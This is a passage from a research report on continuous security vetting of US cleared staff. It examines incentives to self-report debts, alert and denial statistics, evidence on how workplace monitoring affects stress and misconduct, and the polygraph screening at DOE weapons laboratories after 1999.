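Before continuous vetting, employees might get away with not reporting a debt. According to ClearanceJobs, someone could leave a bankruptcy unreported and hope it would look old by the next reinvestigation. Lawyers who represent clearance holders now warn in ClearanceJobs that if the government finds a problem first, failing to report it can become a second security concern.

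Employees can still benefit from hiding money trouble that doesn't appear in their credit file. A gambler who is draining a savings account or living on loans from relatives may go unnoticed for a long time. Such people also have more to fear from disclosure, because an investigator who hears about the debt will ask what caused it, and gambling, heavy drinking or drug use would raise further concerns. Employees therefore have the strongest incentive to report ordinary debts with an innocent cause, and a weaker incentive to report some of the debts that worry security offices most.

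### One debt, reported early or hidden

In this invented case, a contractor with a Secret clearance falls behind on a $12,000 credit-card balance after her husband loses his job. The table covers the period from her first missed payment to a decision, and its outcomes are inferred from the rules.

| Stage | She reports early | She says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| First month | Sees a non-profit credit counsellor and tells her security officer | Ignores the lender's letters |
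| Third month | Starts a repayment plan | Misses a third payment |
| Day 120 | Has records of her payments | The debt passes the reporting limit, and she doesn't report it |
| Credit alert | An analyst sees that she had already reported the problem | An analyst sees a new and unreported problem |
| Follow-up | Officials may ask for proof that the plan is working | Officials ask about the debt and why she hid it |
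| Mitigation | Job loss, counselling and repayment | Job loss, but she did not act responsibly |
| Likely decision | Keeps her clearance, perhaps with conditions | May keep it, but has to answer concerns about both money and honesty |

Reviewing an alert can be fairly quick. ExecutiveGov reports that the Department of Homeland Security took an average of 13 days to review its alerts in a recent quarter of 2026. A case that needs further investigation can take much longer.

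The employee who stayed silent can still limit the damage if she acts in time. Under Guideline E, on personal conduct, ODNI lets adjudicators give credit for a prompt, good-faith effort to correct an omission, but only if the person makes it before being confronted with the facts. Telling the security officer on day 130 could therefore help her a good deal, and much more than making the same admission after an investigator calls.

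Early reporting may also allow an employee to keep a clearance under conditions set by the agency, such as sending in regular financial statements or attending counselling. Jones notes in *Security Clearance Denial Rates* that DCSA's conditional clearances cover five guidelines, including finances, but not personal conduct. An employee who could qualify with a debt alone might not if they had also lied about it.

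If DCSA moves to revoke the clearance, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals first reviews the statement of reasons. The office completes 95 per cent of these reviews in under 45 days, according to ISOO's minutes. Jones says the employee then has 20 days to respond.

Officials say that people who come forward can expect help as well as leniency. The Defense Department official who urged staff to report trouble before an alert also predicted that those who did would most likely get some form of assistance, according to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. However, ODNI's directive on self-reporting doesn't require agencies to offer assistance, but does require them to share reports that raise a security concern with insider-threat or law-enforcement officials, as appropriate. An employee who knew this might reasonably see a credit counsellor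 before going to the security office, provided they met the reporting deadline.

### What the alerts reveal about concealment

If continuous vetting rewards early reporting, people should report most of their debts before an alert arrives. The published figures are not a proper test of this because they combine debts with arrests and all other issues.

Roughly half of alerts have concerned problems that nobody had reported in advance, though the share varies with the population and the year. DCSA received 19,000 alerts on 14,000 contractors during part of fiscal 2021, and the contractors had not reported 8,000 of the problems (42 per cent) beforehand, according to ClearanceJobs' *8,000 Continuous Vetting Alerts Were Not Reported Beforehand by Clearance Holders*. The article wrongly describes the non-reporters as 48 per cent of all cleared contractors, when only about 6 per cent of contractors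 had any alert. Another ClearanceJobs article gives the same two totals for part of fiscal 2022, so one of the articles may have the year wrong. Across everyone DCSA monitored in fiscal 2022, the unreported share was about 58 per cent.

These shares can make concealment sound more common than it is. By June 2024, the government had received 54,000 alerts that year about unreported matters, with 4.4 million people enrolled, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Security Clearance Reform Makes All of Government More Efficient* (2024). That is about one alert for every 81 people. Most of the rest presumably had nothing to report, so this figure doesn't measure honesty either. To find out how often people hide debts, researchers would need to know how many had a reportable debt.

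In Federal News Network's *'Trusted Workforce 2.0' ushers in new era of personnel vetting*, one official said that some people "forgot to report" arrests, foreign travel and financial or civil actions against them. Forgetting a bankruptcy is less plausible than forgetting a foreign trip, but someone could well not know that a debt becomes reportable after 120 days. If a credit alert arrives before then, DCSA may count the debt as previously unknown even though the federal minimum did not yet require a report.

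The government could distinguish between some of these explanations using data it already collects. The Performance Accountability Council publishes a quarterly chart that splits alerts by whether the person had already reported the issue. A version for financial alerts alone would show whether early reporting of debts has become more common since continuous vetting began. The council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) also mentions plans to let people self-report through an online portal. If unreported debts fell sharply once reporting became easier, forgetfulness or inconvenience would look like a better explanation than fear.

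Even good data on financial alerts would miss hidden debts, which matter most for this question. An employee who hides gambling losses from the credit agencies never triggers an alert. Detecting such cases would take an anonymous survey of vetted staff about debts they had hidden and advice they had avoided.

### The 378 denials

People often describe financial problems as the leading reason for losing a clearance, and the figure they cite most often is that such problems featured in 378 of 486 contractor denials in 2017. Jones traces both numbers to a letter of 13 October 2017 to Representative Elijah Cummings from the director of the Defense Security Service, which then oversaw contractors' clearances.

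The count covers only denials issued in 2017 up to mid-October, to contractor staff who had received an interim decision between 2014 and 2016. Although 78 per cent of these denials involved money, many cited several guidelines, so finance was not necessarily the deciding factor in all 378. The count doesn't show how likely a person with debts is to be denied, because the letter doesn't give the number of people with debts who were approved.

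The same letter lists the grounds for 114 suspensions in fiscal 2017, and money hardly features. The table shows how the two lists differ.

| Grounds cited | Among 114 suspensions | Among 486 denials |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 39 | 63 |
| Drugs | 14 | 66 |
| Personal conduct | 14 | 102 |
| Psychological conditions | 11 | 2 |
| Finances | 6 | 378 |

An employee who reports a debt may fear losing access to classified work the next day. Such suspensions seem to have been rare among contractors in 2017, but their number may have changed since continuous vetting became routine.

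Newer sources rank financial problems first but don't give comparable counts. ClearanceJobs reported that they were the top cause of denials and revocations for the Defense Department and its contractors in fiscal 2022, ahead of personal conduct and crime. Its other article from that year lists the same five guidelines in the same order, but as the issues that investigations most often identified. The two lists measure different things, since most people with an identified issue keep their clearance. The Military Times analysis of military cases, described earlier, also ranked financial problems first.

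The overall risk of denial or revocation is small. Jones reports that DCSA's adjudicators closed 836,461 cases in fiscal 2021 and denied or revoked 1,810, or 0.22 per cent, though some of those cases were not about clearances. Even if all 1,810 had begun with an unreported alert, they would equal less than 2 per cent of the roughly 110,000 unreported matters that DCSA found the following year. The comparison is crude because it uses two different years and some people had more than one alert. The rate for serious debts could also be well above the average. But the comparison suggests that most alerts end without anyone losing a clearance.

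Many more people receive a warning than lose a clearance. In fiscal 2021, DCSA sent about 16,380 preliminary letters stating that it intended to deny or revoke a clearance, and about 1,744 final letters. Jones cautions against assuming that the difference is the number of people who successfully defended themselves, because DCSA doesn't explain either figure. Still, an employee deciding whether to report a debt may fear a preliminary letter as much as the small chance of losing the clearance.

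More recent government-wide data may not be reliable enough to improve on these estimates. GAO found that more than 60 per cent of the clearance data it reviewed was unreliable. According to Jones, the errors affected counts of completed decisions at six of the seven agencies, and one agency reported 839 decisions in a category where GAO could find only 142.

The 2017 letter also contains some direct evidence of non-disclosure. Of the 486 people who were denied, 165 had been given interim clearances, and 151 of those (31 per cent of everyone denied) had undisclosed problems that investigators found only later. Jones points out that the letter gives non-disclosure as the reason these people got interim clearances, not as the reason for the final denials, although commentators sometimes conclude that they were denied for lying. Personal conduct, the guideline that covers dishonesty, appears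 in only 102 of the 486 denials, so at least 49 of the 151 did not cite it. The letter doesn't show how many of the undisclosed problems were debts. It also covers applicants rather than employees, and hiding a debt from a single investigation is a different risk from hiding one while the government keeps checking your credit file.

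## What does being monitored do to trust, effort and the wish to stay?

On average, monitored employees report slightly more stress and slightly less job satisfaction than other staff, and perform about as well. Monitoring can still deter theft and fraud, especially when it targets one kind of misconduct that it can reliably detect. People's resentment of monitoring seems to depend on how intrusive it is, how openly the employer explains it and whether they think the employer treats them fairly. Nearly all of this evidence comes from activity monitoring in routine jobs, so it is a weak guide to whether continuous vetting makes cleared staff want to leave.

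### The average effects

Two meta-analyses have pooled the results of earlier studies on electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to record how people do their jobs. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples from 63 studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples with 17,512 people. The same group later expanded its analysis to 94 samples and 23,461 people, but the table uses the 2020 figures. The figures from both meta-analyses are correlations, where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

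| Outcome | 2022 analysis | 2020 analysis | What the 2022 figure means in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.19 | 54% of monitored staff have above-average stress, against 46% of others |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.02 (not significant) | 46% of monitored staff have above-average satisfaction, against 54% of others |
| Performance | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) | No noticeable difference |
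| Rule-breaking | 0.09 | No separate figure | 54% of monitored staff break rules more than average, against 46% of others |

The last column assumes that the employer monitors half its staff and that scores follow a bell curve. On the higher 2020 estimate for stress, the split would be about 58 to 42. Even a manager who knew everyone well would struggle to notice differences of this size. Siegel and colleagues argue that they still matter because people may be monitored for many hours a day over several years. That could be right if the stress builds up, but people may also get used to being watched. Ravid and colleagues list this among the unanswered questions.

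The correlations also vary a lot between workplaces. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and rule-breaking has a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.16. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with more rule-breaking in about 71 per cent of settings and with less in the rest. The correlation with performance would fall between −0.21 and 0.19 in most settings, so monitoring may well help in some places and do harm in others.

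It is less clear that monitoring causes the stress. In laboratory studies, where researchers decide whom to monitor, Siegel and colleagues found no correlation between monitoring and stress (0.00, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.10). In field studies the correlation was 0.16. They conclude that laboratory studies underestimate the effect, since participants have no pay or job at stake. But nearly all the field studies compared people who were already under more or less monitoring. For example, employers monitor call centres heavily, but call-centre work may be stressful for other reasons.

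The figure for rule-breaking has the same weakness. Only one of the studies behind it took place in a laboratory, and an employer with a theft problem has more reason than others to install monitoring. The measure also covers anything from working slowly to humiliating a colleague, and it relies on what employees say about themselves or each other.

The average effect on performance is close to zero, and this result is firmer because the confidence interval is narrow (−0.06 to 0.03). Ravid and colleagues found a small gain in people's core tasks (0.11), but none in what they contribute beyond those tasks. Staff may be shifting their effort towards whatever the system counts. *The Invisible Eye* (Bhave, 2014) describes an earlier survey of a single firm in which 80 per cent of monitored employees thought the quantity of their work mattered most to their ratings, while 85 per cent of their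 unmonitored colleagues thought quality did.

### Why monitoring might backfire

In *Stripped of agency*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) argue that monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility for their own conduct. Thiel told BRINK, a business news site, that people under frequent monitoring stop feeling that they control their choices, so they feel less morally responsible for them and break more rules.

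The researchers first surveyed more than 100 US employees, according to their own summary, reposted by the consultancy EQ Consultants. Monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. Because a survey can't show whether the monitoring or the misbehaviour came first, the researchers then ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees tasks on which they could cheat and told half of them they would be electronically monitored. Those who expected monitoring were more likely to cheat.

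Press coverage conflated the two studies. *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off*, a Fortune article (Mellor, 2022), adds in its headline that monitored staff may slow down and even steal more. Those findings come from the survey, so they are only correlations. The experiment showed more cheating on a set task, among people who had no lasting relationship with whoever was watching them and presumably little to fear if caught. It is good evidence that surveillance can encourage cheating when the penalties are weak, but much poorer evidence about an office where people could lose their jobs for cheating.

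Resentment could also explain the result. Someone who takes monitoring as a sign of distrust may cheat to get even, without feeling any less responsible for it. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, found support for this in a laboratory game where one player, the principal, depends on the effort of another, the agent. The principal can set a minimum before the agent decides how much to do. Most agents did less when the principal set one, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a signal of distrust.

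Control did not always leave the principal worse off, because a minimum also forces effort from people who would otherwise give none. In an invented example, eight agents would freely give 20 units of effort each and two would give none, for a total of 160. If the principal sets a minimum of 5, the two shirkers give 5 each, but the other eight take offence and cut their effort to 12, so the total falls to 106. If the minimum is 20, all ten must give at least that much, and the total is at least 200. Light control can therefore be worse than either no control or strict control, because it offends willing workers while adding little effort from the unwilling.

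The game tests control by setting a minimum, which is different from watching someone. Its results therefore apply better to strict rules about output than to software that records logins. The players were also strangers in an experiment, whereas an employee has years of other evidence about whether the employer trusts them.

Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, tested the effect of observation at a plant in southern China owned by one of the world's largest mobile phone makers. Managers could see every assembly line across the open floor. Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students undercover on the lines for a month, and they found workers putting a lot of effort into hiding what they did. Much of what the workers hid was useful. If a manager caught them working around a problem, the manager would blame the problem on their departure from the official procedure.

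Bernstein had planned to make the lines even easier to observe. Then an operator told one of his student observers that her line would be much more productive with curtains around it, and he tested her idea instead. He randomly chose two of about 16 lines, each with a day and a night crew, and curtained them off for five months. Output on the curtained lines rose from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, while output on the other lines fell from 219 to 218. Relative to the other lines, the curtained lines gained about 25 units an hour, or 11.5 per cent.

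The gain is unlikely to have come from people working harder because they knew researchers were studying them. The crew on the night shift when the curtains went up thought the curtains were for the day shift, and it improved as much as the day crew did. The size of the gain is less certain. Bernstein's other estimates range from about 15 to 25 units, and the most cautious method gives 21, with a confidence interval of roughly 2 to 40. There were only four curtained crews, so something unusual about one or two of them could have made a large difference to the result.

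Behind the curtain, workers moved to whichever station had a bottleneck, learned each other's jobs and tried out ideas before having to justify them to a manager. They also faced fewer interruptions from outside. Previously, they had often slowed or stopped the line and waited for an engineer, in one case for two hours.

The factory still monitored these workers. Engineers could follow each line's output on their computers, and the workers could see one another. The experiment is therefore evidence against letting managers watch every step of people's work, but it leaves open whether measuring the results does any harm. The operators also said the curtain made the line feel more like a team, so some of the gain may have come from that rather than from privacy.

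### Where monitoring deters misconduct

The average effect on performance leaves out some cases where monitoring is most likely to work. For example, Siegel and colleagues excluded studies that tracked whether hospital staff washed their hands, because hand-washing is a single, well-defined behaviour. Security monitoring often has similarly narrow targets, such as copying protected files.

Theft by restaurant staff is one such target. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 US restaurants from five chains that installed software to catch servers stealing, for instance by pocketing a customer's cash and then cancelling the sale. Each week the software sent managers a list of cases too blatant for the server to explain away. The vendor's installation team moved from place to place on its own schedule, so a restaurant's installation date had little to do with how much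 its staff stole. The researchers could therefore compare restaurants that already had the software with those still waiting for it.

Theft that the software could identify fell by 22 per cent, or $24 a week per restaurant. The effect grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, about 7 per cent, and tips went up slightly as a share of the bill.

Revenue rose by more than 120 times the $24 fall in identified theft, so that fall can't account for the rise. Either servers had been stealing far more than the software could prove, or they worked harder for tips once stealing became riskier. Pierce and colleagues favour the second explanation, and the better tips fit it. Some servers may also have switched to forms of theft that the software missed, but if many had, revenue would probably not have risen so much.

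These results count against the idea that monitoring generally makes people behave worse. Most of the improvement came from existing staff who changed their behaviour, and the published version of *Cleaning House* reached the same conclusion. The software also affected who stayed. Servers with a record of suspicious transactions were more likely to leave than their colleagues, and they rarely left within two weeks of a report to management, which suggests that they were not fired. Honest servers worked about two and a quarter more hours a week. An employer would welcome this kind of turnover. The study did not measure whether the honest servers liked the software.

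*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment on fraud at a US telemarketing company. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, it involved 768 employees who phoned people to ask for donations to a non-profit and could report pledges that nobody had made. The researchers varied how closely the company checked these reports, while the staff kept working for their usual managers.

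A significant fraction of the callers cheated more when the risk of getting caught fell, as a simple economic model predicts, but a substantial share did not respond to the change. Those who cheated more tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring, according to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that catalogues such trials. Unfair treatment may have led them to cheat, or they may have seen the employer that way to justify their cheating.

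Other field studies link monitoring to better work, although their designs are weaker. In two call centres, Bhave found that employees who were monitored more often by their supervisors did better work and gave more help beyond their formal duties. He found no significant link between monitoring and rule-breaking. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, collected data twice from 223 employees in China. Performance was better both where monitoring was meant to help people improve and where it was meant to prevent misconduct. The researchers did not decide who was monitored in either study, so the link with better work may exist simply because good supervisors monitor more.

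The restaurant and call-centre results conflict less with the experiment by Thiel and colleagues than they seem to. Monitoring raises the risk of getting caught only for the acts it detects. Staff who resent it can respond in other ways, such as taking longer breaks or helping colleagues less. Logging access to files might therefore reduce both copying and goodwill. To test this, researchers would have to measure both kinds of behaviour in the same workplace before and after monitoring began. The restaurant study comes closest, and it found that both improved, but its servers earned more by serving customers well. Staff on a fixed salary don't have that incentive to put their effort into something useful.

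The potential benefits of monitoring also vary by employer. A restaurant saves money by preventing many small thefts, whereas a security office is usually trying to stop a few very serious ones. A small average loss of job satisfaction could be worth accepting if monitoring prevented even one major leak. None of these studies covered leaks or espionage, so they don't show how often monitoring would prevent a major leak.

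### What makes the harm larger or smaller

Comparing types of monitoring gives more consistent results than comparing monitoring with no monitoring. Ravid and colleagues pooled studies that compared more intrusive systems with less intrusive ones, and more open systems with more secretive ones. They classed a system as intrusive if it tracked more things, singled out individuals or gave staff little say over how and when it operated.

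| Change in the monitoring | Link with staff attitudes | Link with performance |
|---|---|---|
| More intrusive | −0.17 | −0.22 |
| More control for staff | 0.24 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| More open | 0.24 | 0.10 (not significant) |

More intrusive monitoring was associated with worse attitudes and worse performance, so employers seem to gain nothing from the extra intrusion. But the performance result is only just statistically significant and comes from six samples.

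Openness had a fairly strong link (a correlation of 0.29) with organisational commitment, the closest measure of the wish to stay in either meta-analysis. In the terms of the earlier table, about 62 per cent of staff under the more open system would have above-average commitment, against 38 per cent under the more secretive one. Whether people were monitored at all had a weaker and very uncertain link with commitment (−0.10, confidence interval −0.37 to 0.18). How an employer monitors its staff may therefore matter more to their commitment than whether it monitors them. Some of the link between openness and commitment probably runs the other way, since people who already like their employer may be more likely to describe its monitoring as open.

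The results for trust are similar. Monitored staff felt more strongly that their employer had invaded their privacy (0.34), but they did not rate it significantly less fair (−0.04). They rated it fairer when the monitoring was more open (0.22). Apparently, people can dislike being watched and still accept that their employer has a good reason, provided it tells them what it is doing.

The evidence on the purpose of monitoring is more mixed. Ravid and colleagues found that attitudes were worse when employers monitored to judge performance or prevent losses (−0.20), and slightly better when they did so for safety or administration (0.05). Both kinds of monitoring were associated with better work on core tasks, but monitoring without a stated reason was not. Siegel and colleagues found no reliable difference between monitoring for performance and monitoring with no stated reason, and estimated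 slightly less stress when the employer gave no reason. Giving staff a reason takes little effort and is sensible, but nobody has shown that it reduces stress.

Ravid and colleagues also conclude that monitoring is stressful whatever its purpose. Their figures support this for performance monitoring and for monitoring without a stated purpose. For safety and administrative monitoring, the closest match to security work, the correlation with stress was 0.16 across four samples, but the confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.37, which is compatible with no effect.

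Performance targets and automated feedback may worsen the effects of monitoring. Siegel and colleagues found a stronger link between monitoring and lower satisfaction where staff had targets to meet (−0.25 against −0.08), but only two samples, with 120 people in total, had targets. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 where the system gave feedback and −0.02 where it did not. However, all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, and three of the four with feedback came from real workplaces. The gap may reflect the difference between students in an experiment and people at work, and have little to do with feedback.

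Perceived fairness matters in studies that otherwise reach different conclusions. Thiel told BRINK that monitoring did not lead to misbehaviour in organisations that generally treated their employees well, because their staff were less likely to feel that they had lost control. In the study by Nagin and colleagues, the staff who took advantage of weaker checks were those who felt badly treated. If an employer is unfair, its staff may therefore cheat when it relaxes monitoring and resent it when it tightens monitoring. This makes it risky to apply an average from many firms to any one of them.

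### From call centres to cleared work

The main limit of this research is that the monitoring and the jobs it covers differ from those this report is about. Both meta-analyses cover monitoring of people's work, not checks on their debts or arrests. Most of the studies Siegel and colleagues found took place in call centres or laboratories, and in one, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Half of the studies dated from 2009 or earlier.

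The gains in restaurants and call centres may not carry over to scientists and engineers. Bhave summarises laboratory experiments in which people under electronic monitoring did better at simple tasks but no better, and sometimes worse, at complex ones. The review *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* found that monitoring seems to increase motivation mainly in simple, repetitive work, and it calls for more research on knowledge workers. The hidden workarounds in Bernstein's factory may be a better guide to research, which also depends on trying things that may not work.

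Continuous vetting differs from performance monitoring in ways that could make it easier or harder to bear. Its purpose is explicit, the government publishes the types of database it searches, and it sets no targets. Someone with no alerts may not notice it for years, so it should cause less day-to-day stress than software that times every call. But it examines people's private lives, they can't limit what it searches, and a bad result can end their career. The research on intrusiveness suggests that these features would harm attitudes, though by how much is a guess.

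Several US agencies used a harsher kind of check in 2025, polygraph tests to look for leakers. An agency that tests a whole team to find one leaker treats the rest as suspects, and agents in Kosfeld and Falk's game resented the same signal of distrust. The tests may also have deterred some leaks, as closer checks deterred some false pledges in the call centre. Polygraphs at the US nuclear-weapons laboratories are a closer precedent for research staff than anything in the meta-analyses.

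Many federal employees left in 2025 because of job cuts and buyouts, so a rise in departures after a round of polygraphs that year would not show that the tests caused it. Hagel's criticism of over-inspection in the nuclear forces is just as hard to interpret, because the earlier cheating scandal would itself have damaged morale.

The averages suggest that ordinary monitoring drives few people to quit. If the correlation between dissatisfaction and quitting were as high as 0.3, a correlation of 0.10 between monitoring and dissatisfaction would imply one of only 0.03 between monitoring and quitting. This estimate leaves out other reasons to leave, such as distrust or a wish for privacy. It also leaves out practical problems with vetting, such as the unresolved alerts that kept some MANTECH staff from moving to new programmes. Being kept from the work they want may give people a stronger reason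 to leave than knowing a computer is checking their credit file.

Because staff were enrolled in continuous vetting at different times, researchers could test whether it increases resignations as well as whether it reduces visits to therapists. Pierce and colleagues used the staggered arrival of the restaurant software in a similar way. If resignations did not rise, the result would be harder to interpret. A call-centre worker who hates monitoring can look for an employer that does less of it, but cleared staff who move to another cleared job remain under the same vetting. They would have to give up cleared work to escape it, so some may stay in jobs where they no longer feel trusted.

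## What happened to open collaboration when research institutions tightened vetting?

Scientists mostly kept working together when institutions tightened vetting, but some avoided topics, partners or conversations that might draw suspicion. The clearest effects were among US scientists with Chinese collaborators, who fell behind in federal funding and citations after investigations began in 2018. At the nuclear-weapons laboratories, staff described a collapse in morale, but one laboratory's director saw no unusual rise in departures. Research on dangerous pathogens grew after the government began vetting everyone who handled them, though each paper cost more. In each case, budgets, access to materials or the political climate changed at the same time, so vetting can explain only part of what happened.

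### The weapons laboratories after 1999

The US Department of Energy's three nuclear-weapons laboratories are Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. In May 1999 a congressional committee reported that China had stolen classified information on seven US warheads (Congressional Research Service, 2000). The FBI investigated Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, who went to jail that December to await trial. Lee pleaded guilty in September 2000 to one felony count of unlawfully retaining national defence information, according to Specter, the senator who led an inquiry into the case.

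The US Department of Energy had used polygraphs (lie detectors) to investigate particular incidents, but in 1999 it began using them to screen staff. According to Cumming (2003), in *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department first planned to test about 800 people, and Congress raised the number to 13,000 in October 1999 and to about 20,000 the following year. Officials then removed people who had been counted twice, which left about 16,000. Examiners could ask only about matters such as espionage, sabotage, leaks and unauthorised foreign contacts, so the test did not cover debts or mental health.

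Officials expected polygraphs to deter some leaks and reveal others early enough to limit the damage. They had good reason to think security was weak, because a presidential advisory board had examined about 115 earlier reviews of the department and repeatedly found the same serious failings.

A second scandal followed in 2000, when two hard drives of nuclear-weapons data went missing at Los Alamos and turned up weeks later behind a photocopier. Baker and Hamilton (2000) reviewed the incident for the president in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* and concluded that the Lee case, the search for the drives and a recent fire had together "devastated morale and productivity" at Los Alamos. FBI agents had moved into the offices, prosecutors were questioning colleagues before a grand jury, and some staff had taken out second mortgages to pay lawyers.

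Baker and Hamilton also found signs that fear of prosecution was making staff less candid about security lapses. One employee recalled that officials had encouraged people to report violations a few years earlier, then "started coming after us" when reports increased. Another had once been willing to work with the security office but no longer intended to talk to anybody. A laboratory spokesman said in The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* that people who expect a criminal investigation will think twice before reporting a violation. A misplaced disk doesn't show up in an outside database as an unpaid debt does, so the security office may depend entirely on someone reporting it. The two reviewers recommended ending the department's "zero tolerance" policy for this reason.

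Accounts of departures conflict. One employee told Baker and Hamilton that the laboratory had lost half its computing-science staff in three years because of the emphasis on punishment. John Browne, the director of Los Alamos, said in Route Fifty's *Lab focuses on retaining staff* (2000) that overall attrition had not changed appreciably from the past five years. Both could be roughly right, because Browne admitted to losses in computer science, and a small group can shrink a lot without changing the total much. But the employee's figure is unverified, and Browne was trying to recruit, so he had good reason to sound calm.

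Browne thought private-sector jobs and cuts to research and travel budgets had done just as much as security to make people leave. An account in HPCwire (2000) supports him. It describes a Los Alamos employee who left for a software company with four colleagues. He said he hadn't minded earning 30 per cent less than in the private sector, "but you can only put up with so much". His new job came with a much higher salary and stock options, so the technology boom made it easier to act on whatever had annoyed him.

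Recruitment figures are just as hard to interpret. Sandia hired fewer than 100 people in 2000, after more than 400 the year before. *Labs Report Hires, Morale Plummeting* (Fleck, 2000) quotes a Sandia vice-president who blamed the fall on budget problems but also said that spy scandals, polygraphs, travel restrictions and micromanagement had hurt morale. In the Congressional Record (2000), a senator who called the laboratories "fragile" because of low morale was trying to raise the cap on their travel spending from $150 million to $200 million. Limits on travel to conferences would reduce collaboration even without tighter vetting.

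Polygraphs probably account for only part of the distress in 2000. The department was still aiming to test about 800 people, so most of the staff whom Congress wanted tested had probably not taken a polygraph when Baker and Hamilton visited in August. The prospect of a test may still have upset them. Scientists told Baker and Hamilton that they strongly opposed polygraphs on philosophical and scientific grounds, but the two reviewers did not try to judge whether the tests were driving people away.

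A commission under John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, then spent more than a year studying science and security across the department. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Hamre writes that each side had lost trust in the other. Security staff thought scientists didn't appreciate the threat and needed detailed rules, while scientists thought the rules were designed to prove compliance rather than to protect secrets. The department had also imposed many of the new measures on laboratories that did no classified work. Hamre wanted the department to protect a few sensitive "islands" well and leave the surrounding "ocean" of unclassified science alone.

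The commission's report, *Science and Security in the 21st Century*, recommended making line managers responsible for security, as they already were for safety. According to the American Institute of Physics, the department said it had begun to carry out 39 of the 45 recommendations.

Most of this evidence concerns morale and recruitment, and very little measures collaboration. Hamre reports that foreign students rose from 16 to 19 per cent of total staff at the department's unclassified laboratories between 1996 and 2000, so those laboratories were evidently still open to foreigners when the crackdown began. These figures don't cover the weapons laboratories, and they end too early to show the full effect of the new rules.

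### How many loyal staff would fail a polygraph?

Many laboratory scientists distrusted the polygraph because they doubted that it worked. Congress asked the National Academies to review the science, and the National Research Council's resulting report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), called the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak". The report's best-known example assumes a workforce of 10,000 people, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning the test has a 90% chance of rating a randomly chosen spy as more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee.

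Examiners can set the test to catch most spies or to clear most loyal staff. The table uses figures reproduced in *Issues Related to Personnel Reliability*, a chapter of a later National Academies study of pathogen laboratories.

| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | About 40 |

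On the first setting, 1,606 people fail and only eight of them are spies, so someone who fails has about a 1 in 200 chance of being one. The general formula is:

chance that a person who fails is a spy = (*s* × *r*) / (*s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*))

Here *s* is the share of spies who fail, *f* is the share of loyal staff who fail, and *r* is the share of spies in the workforce. In the example, *s* is 0.8, *f* is 0.16 and *r* is 0.001, which gives 0.5 per cent. The result is low mainly because spies are rare. If one of ten people with access to a missing file had taken it, *r* would be 0.1, and the same test would give 36 per cent. That is far from proof, but it would help an investigator decide whom to question first.

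Most of the people who failed a much better test would still be innocent. According to Cumming, the American Polygraph Association cites studies in which accuracy ranged from 80 to 98 per cent, mostly in investigations of particular incidents. If the test correctly classified 98 per cent of spies and 98 per cent of loyal staff, about 210 of the 10,000 would fail, and about 200 of those would be loyal.

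Failing the polygraph did not mean dismissal, because the department could not punish anyone on the result alone. But an agency with 1,606 people to clear must either spend a lot on investigations or, as the National Research Council warned, "stall or sacrifice the careers" of many loyal employees. A loyal scientist facing this test has a 16 per cent chance of coming under suspicion, and cannot reliably reduce that chance through honesty or good conduct. Continuous vetting is different because an alert normally begins with a real debt or arrest, even if it sometimes belongs to somebody else.

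Deterrence is the best argument for keeping the polygraph test. A spy who believes that the machine works may confess, stop or never apply, even if it doesn't work, and the National Research Council accepted that polygraphs could be useful in this way. Spencer Abraham, the energy secretary, relied on this argument in 2003 when he decided to keep screening. He also argued that the department used a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The deterrence argument is reasonable, but it depends on people believing in the test. Laboratory scientists were among the least likely to believe in it, and a trained spy might learn to beat it. The Redmond panel, which reviewed the laboratories for Congress in 2000, called the polygraph essential but concluded that it would not work until the people being tested accepted it.

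The Department of Energy gave up most of the programme in 2006. Its *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) replaced it with counterintelligence evaluations every five years for people in certain high-risk posts. Staff now take a polygraph only in particular cases, such as after a suspicious foreign contact, for a posting that requires one or through random selection. The number covered fell from an earlier estimate of more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to a 2009 update of the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The department refused to abolish the tests entirely, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing* notes.

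No published study appears to have examined whether recruitment or joint research improved after the cut among the roughly 18,000 people released from testing. A National Academies committee looked at the laboratories again in 2012 and, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager, found security strong enough to need no special attention. The committee still thought that the government needed to rebuild trust with laboratory managers and stop micromanaging them. Relations were still poor six years after general screening ended, which suggests that polygraphs were never the only problem.

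### Vetting people who handle dangerous pathogens

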